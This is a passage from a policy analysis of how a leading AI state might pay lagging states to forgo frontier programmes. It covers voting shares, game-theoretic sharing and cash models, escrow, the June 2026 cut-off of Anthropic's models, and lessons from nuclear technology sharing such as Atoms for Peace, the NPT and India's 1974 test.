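Votes in a joint project give the recipient influence over what the leader does with its capability, though how much depends on the voting rules. In Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. On major decisions it would need about 15 percentage points more from other members, and members with over a third of the votes could block it together. A member with 5 per cent would affect the outcome only when the others were divided.

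Giving other states votes delays the leader's decisions and reduces its control. If a rival could veto the military use of a new model, the leader would be weaker in a crisis even though the rival had gained no weapon. Voting members can also gain information, because they need to know what a model can do before they vote on releasing it. The leader would give up much less by offering advisory seats, which would still be new to many countries. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN report that looked at a sample of international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them.

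| Payment | Conversion to military power | Rivalry | Revocability | Observability | Passing it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Usually low, but higher in wartime | Leader loses the money | Future instalments only | Low, because it frees other money | Easy |
| Profit shares | As for cash, once paid | Leader or its companies lose income | High for future income | As for cash | Recipient may be able to sell them |
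| Medicines | Very low | Leader loses the doses but not the formula | Future deliveries only | High for the doses, low for the money they free | Resale |
| Software repairs | Low | None, and the leader may gain | None once installed | High | Easy, but mostly harmless |
| Flaw-finding tool | Fast for a state with a cyber force | Small | High if the provider runs it | High if the provider runs it | Recipient can share the flaws it finds |
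| Missile defence | High for a strong rival | Leader loses the equipment | Low, apart from spare parts | Fairly high | Difficult |
| Security guarantee | None directly | The same forces cannot defend everyone at once | High | High, since the leader's own forces carry it out | Impossible |
| Votes | None directly, but they can restrain the leader | Leader loses some control | Depends on the project's charter | High | Members can trade votes |

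### Income, security and independence

Money, a profit share or medicines could satisfy a state that mainly wants income. Such a state probably has no frontier programme to give up and no quarrel with the leader, so the leader can pay it at little risk. A security guarantee and repaired networks would do more for a state that fears a neighbour.

These payments do much less for a state that fears the leader. Money cannot quickly replace a military capability that the state has agreed not to develop, and a guarantee would come from the country it fears. Such a state would want a form of power-sharing, either its own means of defence or a veto strong enough to stop the leader from using AI against it.

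It is also hard to persuade countries to give up independence in exchange for benefits. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that countries outside the leading group want control over AI as well as income from it. They note that earlier benefit-sharing in health and space rarely reduced imbalances of power. For example, countries that allowed others to use their genetic resources for research usually did not receive the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products.

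Cash does the most to make a recipient independent, because the recipient can use it to train engineers or buy technology from a competing supplier. Medicines and hosted tools do the least, because the recipient relies on the supplier to keep providing them. A leading state that wants to avoid strengthening a rival will tend to offer medicines and hosted tools first.

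## Why might a lagging state refuse the payments that are safest for the payer?

Medicines and hosted tools are safe offers for the leader partly because it can stop providing them. For the same reason, a laggard should value them at less than their apparent worth. Suppose the leader promises 10 a year, starting now, if the laggard gives up its frontier programme. With a discount factor of 0.95, the promise is worth 10/0.05 = 200 if the leader is certain to keep it. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that the payments stop for good, it is worth

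10/(1 − 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 42

To make the promise worth 200 again, the leader would have to offer 48 a year.

The risk that the leader stops paying is likely to grow over time. At first the leader pays because the laggard could otherwise race. After some years without a programme, the laggard has lost its engineers and fallen behind, so its threat to race is no longer credible and the leader has less reason to pay. This is a commitment problem in which the payer is the one growing stronger.

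### A model in which the leader shares what it knows

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask whether a leader could share some of its discoveries to deter a laggard from racing. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's list of Trager's publications (*Robert Trager*) includes no later version, so its results are provisional.

The model has two states, each with a stock of AI knowledge counted in whole units. The leader starts G units ahead. In every period each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and has a probability ν (nu) of adding a unit to its stock. At the end of the period, the state that is ahead can hand over as much of its lead as it likes.

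Each unit of knowledge earns α per period, which goes entirely to the leader if only the leader holds the unit and is split equally if both states hold it. Sharing one unit therefore moves α/2 per period from the leader to the laggard.

In each period, a state that does research also has a probability φ (phi) of causing an accident in which both states lose λ. Knowledge that the leader hands over carries no such risk, because the leader has already tested it.

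The states compete to be first to develop what Stafford and Trager call transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Nobody knows how much knowledge it requires, and each new discovery at the frontier has a probability θ (theta) of being the breakthrough. The state that makes it then receives τ (tau) in every later period, the other loses κ (kappa), and neither has any further choices.

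If the states ignore each other's past behaviour, they race or one of them drops out. But they can also sustain a deal in which the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it keeps the breakthrough and hands over one older unit, so the gap stays at G. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, both go back to racing permanently.

No court enforces this deal. It holds because the laggard can resume the race if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a reason to keep paying. The payments preserve this threat by keeping the laggard from falling further behind while the deal lasts, so it can restart from close to its old position.

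### The gap at which both sides keep the deal

In Stafford and Trager's worked case, both states keep the deal if the knowledge gap between them is 2. At a gap of 1 the laggard prefers to race, and at 3 or more the leader stops sharing. The case assumes a discount factor of 0.95, a 0.4 probability of a discovery and a 0.1 probability that a discovery is the breakthrough. Each unit of knowledge is worth 0.9, winning is worth 1 per period and losing is worth −4. Research by one state causes each side expected accident losses of 0.25 per period.

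Solving the model with these numbers gives roughly these values. The leader's gains are calculated at the moment when it has made a discovery and is due to share.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |

The leader is tempted to withhold a unit because keeping it earns an extra 0.45 in every later period, which is worth about 8.6 today. The danger of losing the race outweighs this gain when the laggard is close, but not when the laggard is 3 behind.

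The laggard accepts that the leader will get the breakthrough. On average, the leader makes nine other discoveries first and shares one unit after each. Those nine units give the laggard 4.05 per period, which roughly offsets the 4 it loses once the leader has won. A laggard that is only 1 behind refuses these terms because its own chance of winning is too good to give up.

If losing costs 1 instead of 4, no sharing deal holds at any gap. The laggard would give up the prize however close it was, but the leader refuses to share. Winning is now better than losing by only 2 per period, down from 5, so the leader would rather keep its discoveries and risk a race.

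Stafford and Trager call the pattern in the first case a Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. In the model, the effect does not appear if everyday AI knowledge earns little, because a laggard that is far enough behind then drops out without any payment. It also does not appear if accidents are harmful enough, because the leader will then share even with a very distant laggard, just to keep it from doing its own research.

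Real governments would also have to agree on how large the gap is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint between a leader and a follower six months behind, distinguishes two measures of it. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. If the follower can make the same progress in half the time the leader took, its catch-up time is three months. A leader looking at the calendar lag might think its rival too far behind to be worth paying, while the rival, looking at the catch-up time, might think itself close enough to race.

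### Cheating in secret

The basic model assumes that each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two variations. In one, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's knowledge, but it cannot use its secret discoveries openly, and an accident would reveal the research. Under some parameter values the laggard would cheat, so a leader that foresees this does not sign. Under others the deal holds without monitoring, for instance when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are frequent or severe.

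In the other version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one unit on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but bad luck may end the arrangement: if the leader makes no discoveries for a long time, the gap closes and the leader has nothing left to share, which the laggard can't tell from cheating. Stafford and Trager suggest a practical rule of handing over all methods older than a certain date. This has a similar weakness, since the laggard would have to know what methods the leader had on that date.

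Secrecy about the leader's newest systems is probably the harder problem in AI. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can race or pause, with no side payments, and that face a shared disaster if capabilities get too far ahead of safety. When the risk is high enough, the leading firm pauses while the other catches up. But if firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A lagging state that sees only the leader's public models could learn months too late that the leader had broken a promise.

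### Why deals in money can unravel

If the leader pays in cash instead, the laggard again does no research, but now it receives no knowledge either, so every discovery widens the gap. As the gap grows, the leader has less to fear from a race and is less willing to pay.

In an invented example, the laggard would give up any race once it was 5 units behind. The leader then has no reason to pay at a gap of 5. At a gap of 4, the laggard knows that the next discovery will end its income. If it receives 2 per period until then, and the chance of a discovery is 0.4, its remaining payments are worth

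2/(1 − 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 4.7

If racing now is worth 10 to the laggard, it races. The leader foresees this and won't pay at a gap of 4, so the laggard has to decide at a gap of 3. The same reasoning can apply at each earlier stage, back to the day of signing. With a discovery chance of only 0.1, the remaining payments would be worth about 13.8, so the laggard would wait. Stafford and Trager likewise find that when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off, money deals fail where technology deals hold.

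One large payment in advance does not help, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

Stafford and Trager also find cases where only a deal in money works. The article does not describe them, but the worked case suggests one, in which the laggard has almost no chance of winning but would do research anyway for the income. Its research costs it 1.25 per period, including accidents, and brings it knowledge worth about 3.4. That research lowers the leader's payoff by about 3.7, because the laggard duplicates knowledge that only the leader had. Both therefore do better with a payment of 3 per period than by racing. The leader would keep paying, since skipping a payment would save it 3 but lose it a deal worth about 8.5. If it had promised technology instead, it would gain by breaking the deal, since withholding a unit would save it about 8.6 and lose it a deal worth only about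 6.4. The difference arises because money can be paid in small amounts, while each unit of knowledge is a large, permanent transfer that the leader is tempted to withhold.

Stafford and Trager mention API access in a footnote as another way to compensate the laggard, but they do not model it. API access should work much like a payment in money. The laggard can use the leader's model but learns little about how to build one, so it falls further behind while the deal lasts. Distillation, or training its own model on the outputs of the leader's, would slow this decline, so the laggard has a reason to want the leakage that worries the leader.

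### When catching up makes a race more dangerous

In the sharing model, giving knowledge to a laggard looks fairly safe. But in the second preliminary draft of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that narrowing the gap can raise the risk of a disaster under some conditions and lower it under others.

In this model, learning takes no resources, and both states move through three levels of knowledge by chance. Each state chooses whether to wait, deploy the most powerful system it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful system is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the contest lowers a state's payoff by e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the two states.

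When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win with, the laggard waits. If it catches up, it starts to deploy, which raises the risk of disaster. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it is already cutting corners. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can get the same performance from a system it understands better. In one of the draft's numerical examples, the chance of disaster from each attempt with a given system falls from 11 to 1 per cent.

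Enmity can determine whether a laggard rushes. Suppose the leader will win unless the laggard rushes out a system that has a 30 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Let e, which measures enmity, be the laggard's loss if the leader wins, on a scale where its own win is a loss of 0 and a disaster is a loss of 1. The laggard loses e if it waits and expects to lose 0.11 + 0.59e if it rushes, so it rushes if e is above about 0.27.

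The two models differ mainly in whether the states can make a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard receives knowledge only while it stays out of the race, and either side can punish the other for cheating. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the states share nothing and respond only to their current positions, so neither can punish past cheating. The laggard can also win from behind in this model, whereas in *The IAEA Solution* it must first overtake the leader. Knowledge is harmless in *The IAEA Solution* because the leader has tested it, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* it makes deployment more tempting.

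The results are therefore compatible. Giving a laggard technology may prevent a race if the leader can enforce the restraint it gets in return. Without that restraint, the technology could give a laggard that had no hope of winning a reason to gamble.

Even safety research can backfire. In an example with low enmity, the leader and the laggard both hold back while one is ahead of the other if the most powerful system a state can build carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent. If that risk is below about 17 per cent, both deploy at full power. A leader that helped reduce the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though a much larger reduction would still help.

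### Dependence and the June 2026 cut-off

Middle powers saw an example of a revoked payment in June 2026, when an American order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

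Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported on 13 June that the halt was being called a "wake-up call". By the G7 summit a few days later, people were talking about an American "kill switch" (Euronews, *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

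A customer with a year's access lost about a twentieth of it in the brief shut-off, but the larger effect was on what governments expected. Four months later, Reiners (2026) wrote in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the shut-off was increasing Europe's desire for AI sovereignty. In the opening example, if a government raised its estimate of the yearly chance of a stop from 5 to 20 per cent, the value of the leader's promise would fall from about 103 to 42.

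This worry predates the cut-off. In 2025 the United States required licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later reversed the decision. The same year the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. According to Brookings, Europe, Japan and South Korea cannot match the United States or China, but they need enough capacity and choice to keep dependence from becoming subordination.

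A payer can also coerce a recipient by restricting who else it deals with. Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, with 24 signatories. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that said members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was China's new AI cooperation organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined as well as Pax Silica. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to cover projects unrelated to China, including one that middle powers set up by themselves.

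A laggard should be very wary of giving up its alternatives in exchange for access. In the sharing model, the leader keeps paying because the laggard could go back to racing. A middle power may be unable to race, but it can switch to another supplier or build something with its neighbours. Without those options, it would have little reason to believe the leader's promise to keep paying.

Brookings recommends that middle powers buy and store advanced chips together, keep open-weight models as a fallback, and make sure they can switch providers. These measures would not remove the dependence. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American decisions. But a fallback does reduce the damage from a cut-off. If a ministry loses a model that scores 100 and can switch to one that scores 85, it loses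 15 points instead of 100. It can then accept the better model with much less fear, so the leader's offer may be easier to sell if the recipient has an alternative.

Some recipients can also retaliate, because American companies depend on Europe, Japan and South Korea for chipmaking equipment and materials. Brookings advises these suppliers not to use that dependence to apply pressure, because doing so would invite a confrontation, but it thinks the mutual dependence gives all sides a reason for restraint. A country that supplies nothing the leader needs lacks this protection.

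### Exchanging in stages

The two sides could split the deal into many small exchanges, so that neither risks much in any one of them. The lagging state might pause its programme for three months, receive one instalment, and then decide whether to pause again.

Splitting a deal into small steps does not prevent cheating if both sides know when the deal ends. Suppose there are twenty stages, each side gains 1 from every stage they complete, and a side that cheats takes 5 and ends the deal. In the last four stages, a side gains more by cheating than by completing the stages that remain. Each side therefore expects the other to cheat by then and would rather cheat first, and the same reasoning carries back through the earlier stages until the deal fails. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another stage, carrying on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is more than the 5 from cheating, so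 neither side cheats.

The sharing model has no known endpoint because nobody in it knows which discovery will be the breakthrough, but a real leader might know more. If its laboratories saw that they were a few months from a system that could take over most AI research, the leader would have a private reason to stop paying just when the laggard most needed the payments.

A lagging state may also object to the order of the stages. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, would have had other countries accept controls before the United States gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first, and the talks failed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about other powerful technologies. An AI deal would raise the same dispute, since the laggard can't recover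 the months it spends waiting, and the leader can't take back know-how it has delivered.

### Payment held by a third party

With escrow, a third party holds the payment and releases it when the conditions are met. This works well for money or shares. The leader could place ten years of payments with a neutral country's central bank, which would pay the laggard each year that inspectors confirmed it had no frontier programme. The leader could then no longer stop paying just because it had pulled ahead. But someone has to judge disputes, and the third party must be able to withstand pressure from the leader.

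Escrow could also fix the main weakness of a money deal. The leader would pay the laggard in cash and deposit its training methods with the custodian as it developed them. If the leader stopped paying, the laggard would receive the methods and could start racing again. At the sixfold yearly rate of progress, a laggard whose methods had stood still for three years would need 216 times the leader's compute to match it. If the deposit was never more than a year out of date, the laggard would need at most six times as much. While the payments continued, the laggard would not have the methods and so could not use them to build weapons.

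The laggard would still need chips and engineers who could use the methods. If it kept a large team on standby, the leader might suspect a secret programme. The leader would also have to trust the custodian with its most valuable secrets, and the laggard would have to trust that the deposit was complete. Splitting the material among several custodians lowers the risk of a leak but raises the risk that the leader blocks its release. If any three of five can release it, three dishonest custodians could leak it, and the leader would need to win over three to block it. If all five must agree, a leak is much less likely, but the leader would need to win over only one.

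Escrow works poorly for model weights because they lose most of their value within months as better models appear. The leader would have to keep depositing new weights, and a leader that intended to break the deal could deposit weak models before doing so.

### Access that lasts but stays locked

Special hardware could one day let a laggard run a model in private for as long as it liked without being able to copy it. Such access would avoid a repeat of June 2026 if the laggard trusted the device. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could hide flaws in the part that handles operating licences and use them to restrict the other bloc's chips. They suggest pairing processors from the two blocs and nesting two enclosures, one made by each bloc. Countries outside both blocs could then trust the device as long as they believed the blocs would not collude.

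Locked access protects the laggard from losing the model it has, but freely downloadable models would soon match even a frontier model. The laggard would still depend on the leader to send new models, and the leader could stop. This matters little for a tax office or a hospital, where last year's model still does the work, but permanent access to an ageing model would barely help a state keep up with a rival's armed forces.

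### Would any of this survive a decisive lead?

All these remedies depend on the leader still fearing or needing something. A leader far enough ahead to dominate every other state could pressure the custodian, attack the data centre housing the locked machines, or ignore the laggard's threat to start racing again. Stafford and Trager's model includes no remedy for this, since it ends with the breakthrough and the laggard bears the loss. In practice the laggard might also lose the income from what the leader had shared before.

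A laggard could rely on a threat that doesn't depend on its own AI programme. Fudenberg and Koh point to proposals in which the threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres sustains cooperation between the United States and China. A state with nuclear weapons could also threaten to use them. Both threats might still work against a leader far ahead in AI, but the laggard would have to be sure that the leader's systems could not disarm it first, and it would be least sure just before the breakthrough.

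The other possibility is a deal that keeps the leader from getting that far ahead, by limiting its training or creating a shared veto over its most powerful systems. The leader would then be sharing power, which is a much bigger concession than giving access or money.

Which laggards will sign also depends on how much they fear losing. With the other numbers in the worked case unchanged, a sharing deal at a gap of 2 holds only if the harm from losing is between about 3 and 5.8 per period. Above that range, the laggard prefers to race even if it fully trusts the leader to share. With a harm of 20, both sides would keep the deal only if the laggard were 4 or 5 units behind. A distant laggard might still accept, but a close rival that expected to be dominated would keep racing unless the agreement also restrained the leader.

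## What happened when states shared nuclear technology and supercomputers on conditions?

Governments have already tried similar bargains with nuclear technology and supercomputers. Both are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses, and both have been shared for long enough to show what recipients did with them.

President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace with a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States then supplied research reactors and fuel, trained foreign scientists and published methods it had kept secret. Recipients promised to use the help only for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and to run safeguards, the inspections and records that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

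American officials also wanted influence. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller (2017) cites a 1957 National Security Council report that argued American pre-eminence in civilian nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 put this bargain into law. It let the five states that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, while every other member promised not to acquire any. Article III requires those other members to accept safeguards. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Article VI commits members to negotiate towards disarmament.

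### Was the treaty really a trade?

Stafford and Trager draw on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in their model of a leader sharing its discoveries, and they read the treaty as an exchange of technology for restraint. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology, but they offered other states nothing for accepting the ban. Many of these states refused to forgo a weapon that five countries would keep. Some had bargaining power, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within ten years. In the second half of 1967, the superpowers began revising the draft, adding articles on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

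Dane Swango, who studied the American side of the negotiations, rejects this reading. He argues that Article IV was hardly a concession, because the United States continued its existing aid policy and still chose recipients to suit its wider interests. Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015) review his article and others on the period in *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, and find the idea of a grand bargain too simple. To keep the bomb from friends and enemies alike, the superpowers also threatened sanctions and promised military protection.

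The two readings partly answer different questions. Stafford and Trager show what other states demanded, and Swango shows how little the United States gave up by agreeing. A clause can be necessary to get a signature even when the state offering it gives up almost nothing, and a leading state should want side payments of this kind.

Swango's case is stronger on another point, because the United States also shared nuclear technology with some states that stayed outside the treaty, as Stafford and Trager acknowledge. A payment gives a state a reason to sign only if the state cannot get the same thing without signing. In 1970 a government could refuse the treaty and still hope to buy a reactor. Suppliers closed off that option only after India had used civilian nuclear help to build an explosive device.

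### India's test of 1974

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. The United States had provided the reactor's heavy water. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so India did not need enriched fuel from abroad. India separated the plutonium in its own plant, drawing on methods that the United States had published under Atoms for Peace.

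India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The agreement with Canada did not explicitly rule out such an explosion, and it predated the IAEA, so no international inspectors monitored the reactor. Warburg, a historian of the later American nuclear deal with India, says India secretly used civil assistance to develop explosives.

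The suppliers could still withhold deliveries from India, but cutting it off had much less effect where its engineers had already learned the work. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation and left a power reactor in Rajasthan unfinished, but India completed the reactor by itself in 1981 and later built more of the same type. The American-built reactors at Tarapur were more vulnerable because they needed enriched uranium, which India could not make in quantity. When the United States stopped supplying it, India had to find another source, and France took over in 1982.

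Supplier governments also changed their rules for other buyers. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their exports. In 1978 the United States made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those the buyer had built itself. The group adopted the same rule in 1992.

In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) argues that nuclear assistance became an effective inducement once most major suppliers required recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Case studies of governments' decisions show that the prospect of technology helped persuade some states to join, including Indonesia, Japan and Egypt. More than 190 countries have signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn.

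A government's signature does not prove that the aid changed its plans, because a state that doesn't want the bomb loses little by renouncing it. Gibbons responds that membership matters later, because a state that has joined will face worse consequences if it changes its mind.

The inducement also depends on who else is selling. Egypt has since turned to Russia for its power reactors, and by 2020 it had not accepted the IAEA's strictest inspection terms. Suppliers can also waive their own rules. In 2008, after 34 years of penalties, the United States and the other members of the suppliers' group exempted India because Washington now wanted it as a partner. India still had its weapons and had never signed the treaty.

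### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) offers the broadest evidence that civilian nuclear assistance helped spread nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. States with more of these agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to end up with a bomb. This was true even of help that most suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists or building a research reactor, and Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. He also found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, so his results do not show that exchanging civilian help for a promise not to build weapons failed altogether.

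Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern in 2014 for technical aid from the IAEA. States that received its help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The IAEA, which also inspects civilian programmes, may therefore have helped some states towards acquiring them.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much narrower and more dangerous kind of help. He counted assistance as sensitive if a state received a weapon design, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help in building a plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Twelve states received such assistance between 1958 and 1997. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan), or 25 per cent, had the bomb by 2000, compared with about 4 per cent of the other states in the data.

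Kroenig then estimated how the help changed a state's hazard of acquiring the bomb, meaning the chance that a state without it would acquire it in a given year. His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. With wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government held constant, sensitive assistance raised the hazard by 711 per cent, making it about eight times as high. The estimate is very imprecise because only nine states acquired the bomb in that period. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent range from a little over twice to about 28 times as high.

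Industrial capacity mattered even more than assistance. A state that made its own steel and had a large electricity supply faced a hazard about thirty times that of a state that did not. Sensitive assistance was most dangerous when it went to states that were already well equipped, much as a training recipe for AI is most useful to a state that already has the chips.

Kroenig's definition of sensitive help excludes research and power reactors, so India, the best-known case of misuse, counts in these data as a state that built a bomb without such help. A wider definition would make the gap between recipients and other states look larger.

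### Friends who did not stay friends

The cases behind these numbers include recipients that later became hostile to their supplier or passed nuclear technology on to other states. Between 1958 and 1960 the Soviet Union gave China key parts for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, partly because it feared an American attack on its ally. China tested a bomb in 1964, and by 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops were fighting on their border, so within a decade of helping China the Soviet Union faced a hostile nuclear power next door. In the 1980s China gave Pakistan a weapon design, highly enriched uranium and enrichment technology. From 1987 Pakistan's A. Q. Khan supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

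States often needed help from experienced engineers as well as designs. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at about the speed of sound, tend to crash when inexperienced engineers run them. Chinese technicians therefore stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant worked. Iraq had much less outside help and spent ten years from 1981 trying a series of enrichment methods. A supplier can share a blueprint but withhold much of its value by not sending engineers.

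### States that want a bomb also ask for help

Researchers could not assign nuclear aid at random in any of these studies. A government that secretly wants weapons has a strong reason to seek reactors, training and fuel plants. It may therefore receive more help than others and be more likely to build a bomb, even if the help makes no difference.

States that receive nuclear aid can be more likely to get a bomb even if the aid has no effect, because states that want a bomb may be more likely to obtain aid. Suppose 20 of 100 states want a bomb and half of them obtain aid, while only a tenth of the other 80 do. Suppose also that a fifth of the states that want a bomb eventually get one, with or without aid, and no other states do. Then two of the 18 recipients get a bomb (11 per cent), compared with two of the 82 states without aid (2.4 per cent), a more than fourfold difference.

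Suppliers' choices can add to the problem. In a companion article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) finds that countries gave civilian help mainly for strategic reasons: to strengthen allies, the enemies of their enemies and, among democracies, other democracies. He finds very little sign that concern about proliferation guided them. States with dangerous enemies, which had more reason to want a bomb, thus received more help.

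Suppliers also had commercial motives. Gavin and colleagues point to West Germany, which offered Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology in 1975 to win reactor orders. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. A supplier that sells to any paying customer also sells to governments willing to pay extra for sensitive technology.

Kroenig tried to correct for selection by comparing each recipient with the most similar state that received nothing. The estimated effect grew to more than 1,200 per cent. But he matched states on factors such as wealth, rivalry and alliances, and states alike in all of these can still differ in how badly their leaders want the bomb. His other check addresses this difference more directly. Among 18 states that already had a weapons programme, and so presumably wanted the bomb, sensitive help still raised the hazard, but by 338 per cent rather than the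 original 711. Part of the original effect was therefore probably due to the recipients' own ambition. The remaining effect is still large, as one would expect when the help consists of the machinery for making bomb material.

Selection is a more serious objection to Fuhrmann's result. A training course is more steps away from a bomb than an enrichment plant is, so more of the link between civilian agreements and weapons could come from what governments already intended.

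### Why reactors can hold a state back

Miller re-examined the question for reactors that generate electricity. By 2009, 28 states had built such reactors, started to build them or inherited them at independence, and had never pursued nuclear weapons. Only five states (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had a nuclear energy programme before they began to pursue weapons, and only Argentina had a power reactor running by then. Scholars still debate whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

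Of 33 states that had a nuclear energy programme before they had sought weapons, about 15 per cent later sought them. Miller compared states with and without such programmes from 1954 to 2000 and found that those with programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, or to succeed if they tried.

Miller accepts that power reactors make a bomb technically easier, but finds two political effects that work against getting one. A state that builds reactors attracts attention because it buys from foreign companies, gives spies visible targets and usually has to admit inspectors. It also has more to lose. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most depended on foreign suppliers who could cut them off.

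States that wanted to build a bomb in secret often did better without a nuclear energy programme. Israel built its reactor and reprocessing plant in secret with French help. Iraq rebuilt its programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. In 1983 the CIA could find no weapons programme there, partly because it expected Iraq to use power reactors to pursue a bomb.

Fuhrmann and Miller count different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Most of Fuhrmann's agreements could cover anything from scientific exchanges to a whole power station. A few years of training and a small research reactor teach the recipient a great deal while leaving it almost entirely independent of its suppliers. A country that makes a third of its electricity from imported fuel also learns something, but its suppliers can shut down part of its economy by withholding that fuel. If this difference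 in dependence explains the results, the riskiest civilian payment is one that teaches without creating dependence, and India's CIRUS reactor fits that description well.

### Centrifuges in a sealed box

Some suppliers have tried to let customers use a technology without learning how to make it. The clearest nuclear example is the sealed, or "black box", enrichment plant.

The centrifuge company Urenco grew out of a 1970 agreement between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to develop the machines together. Gavin and colleagues recount that Britain had worried more than the United States about the spread of centrifuges, but decided that a shared programme would make it harder for West Germany to divert uranium to weapons. Washington supported the project because it hoped West Germany would then sign the treaty.

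Three allies shared centrifuge know-how for good reasons but soon lost control of it. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, where they reached a bomb programme.

When France and the United States later wanted Urenco-type centrifuges, the owners therefore kept the design to themselves. Their joint company makes, installs and maintains the machines. The plant's operator feeds in uranium and takes out fuel, but may not open the centrifuges or learn how to build them. France's new plant began production in 2011 and replaced one that used about fifty times as much electricity for the same work, so the customer did receive something valuable.

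A sealed centrifuge protects the supplier's secrets but does not control what the customer makes with it. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, about 4 per cent of reactor fuel and about 90 per cent of weapons-grade uranium. Enriching uranium to 4 per cent takes about two-thirds of the work needed to make it weapons-grade. A government that seized the plant could enrich reactor fuel further in the same machines, so the arrangement still needs inspectors.

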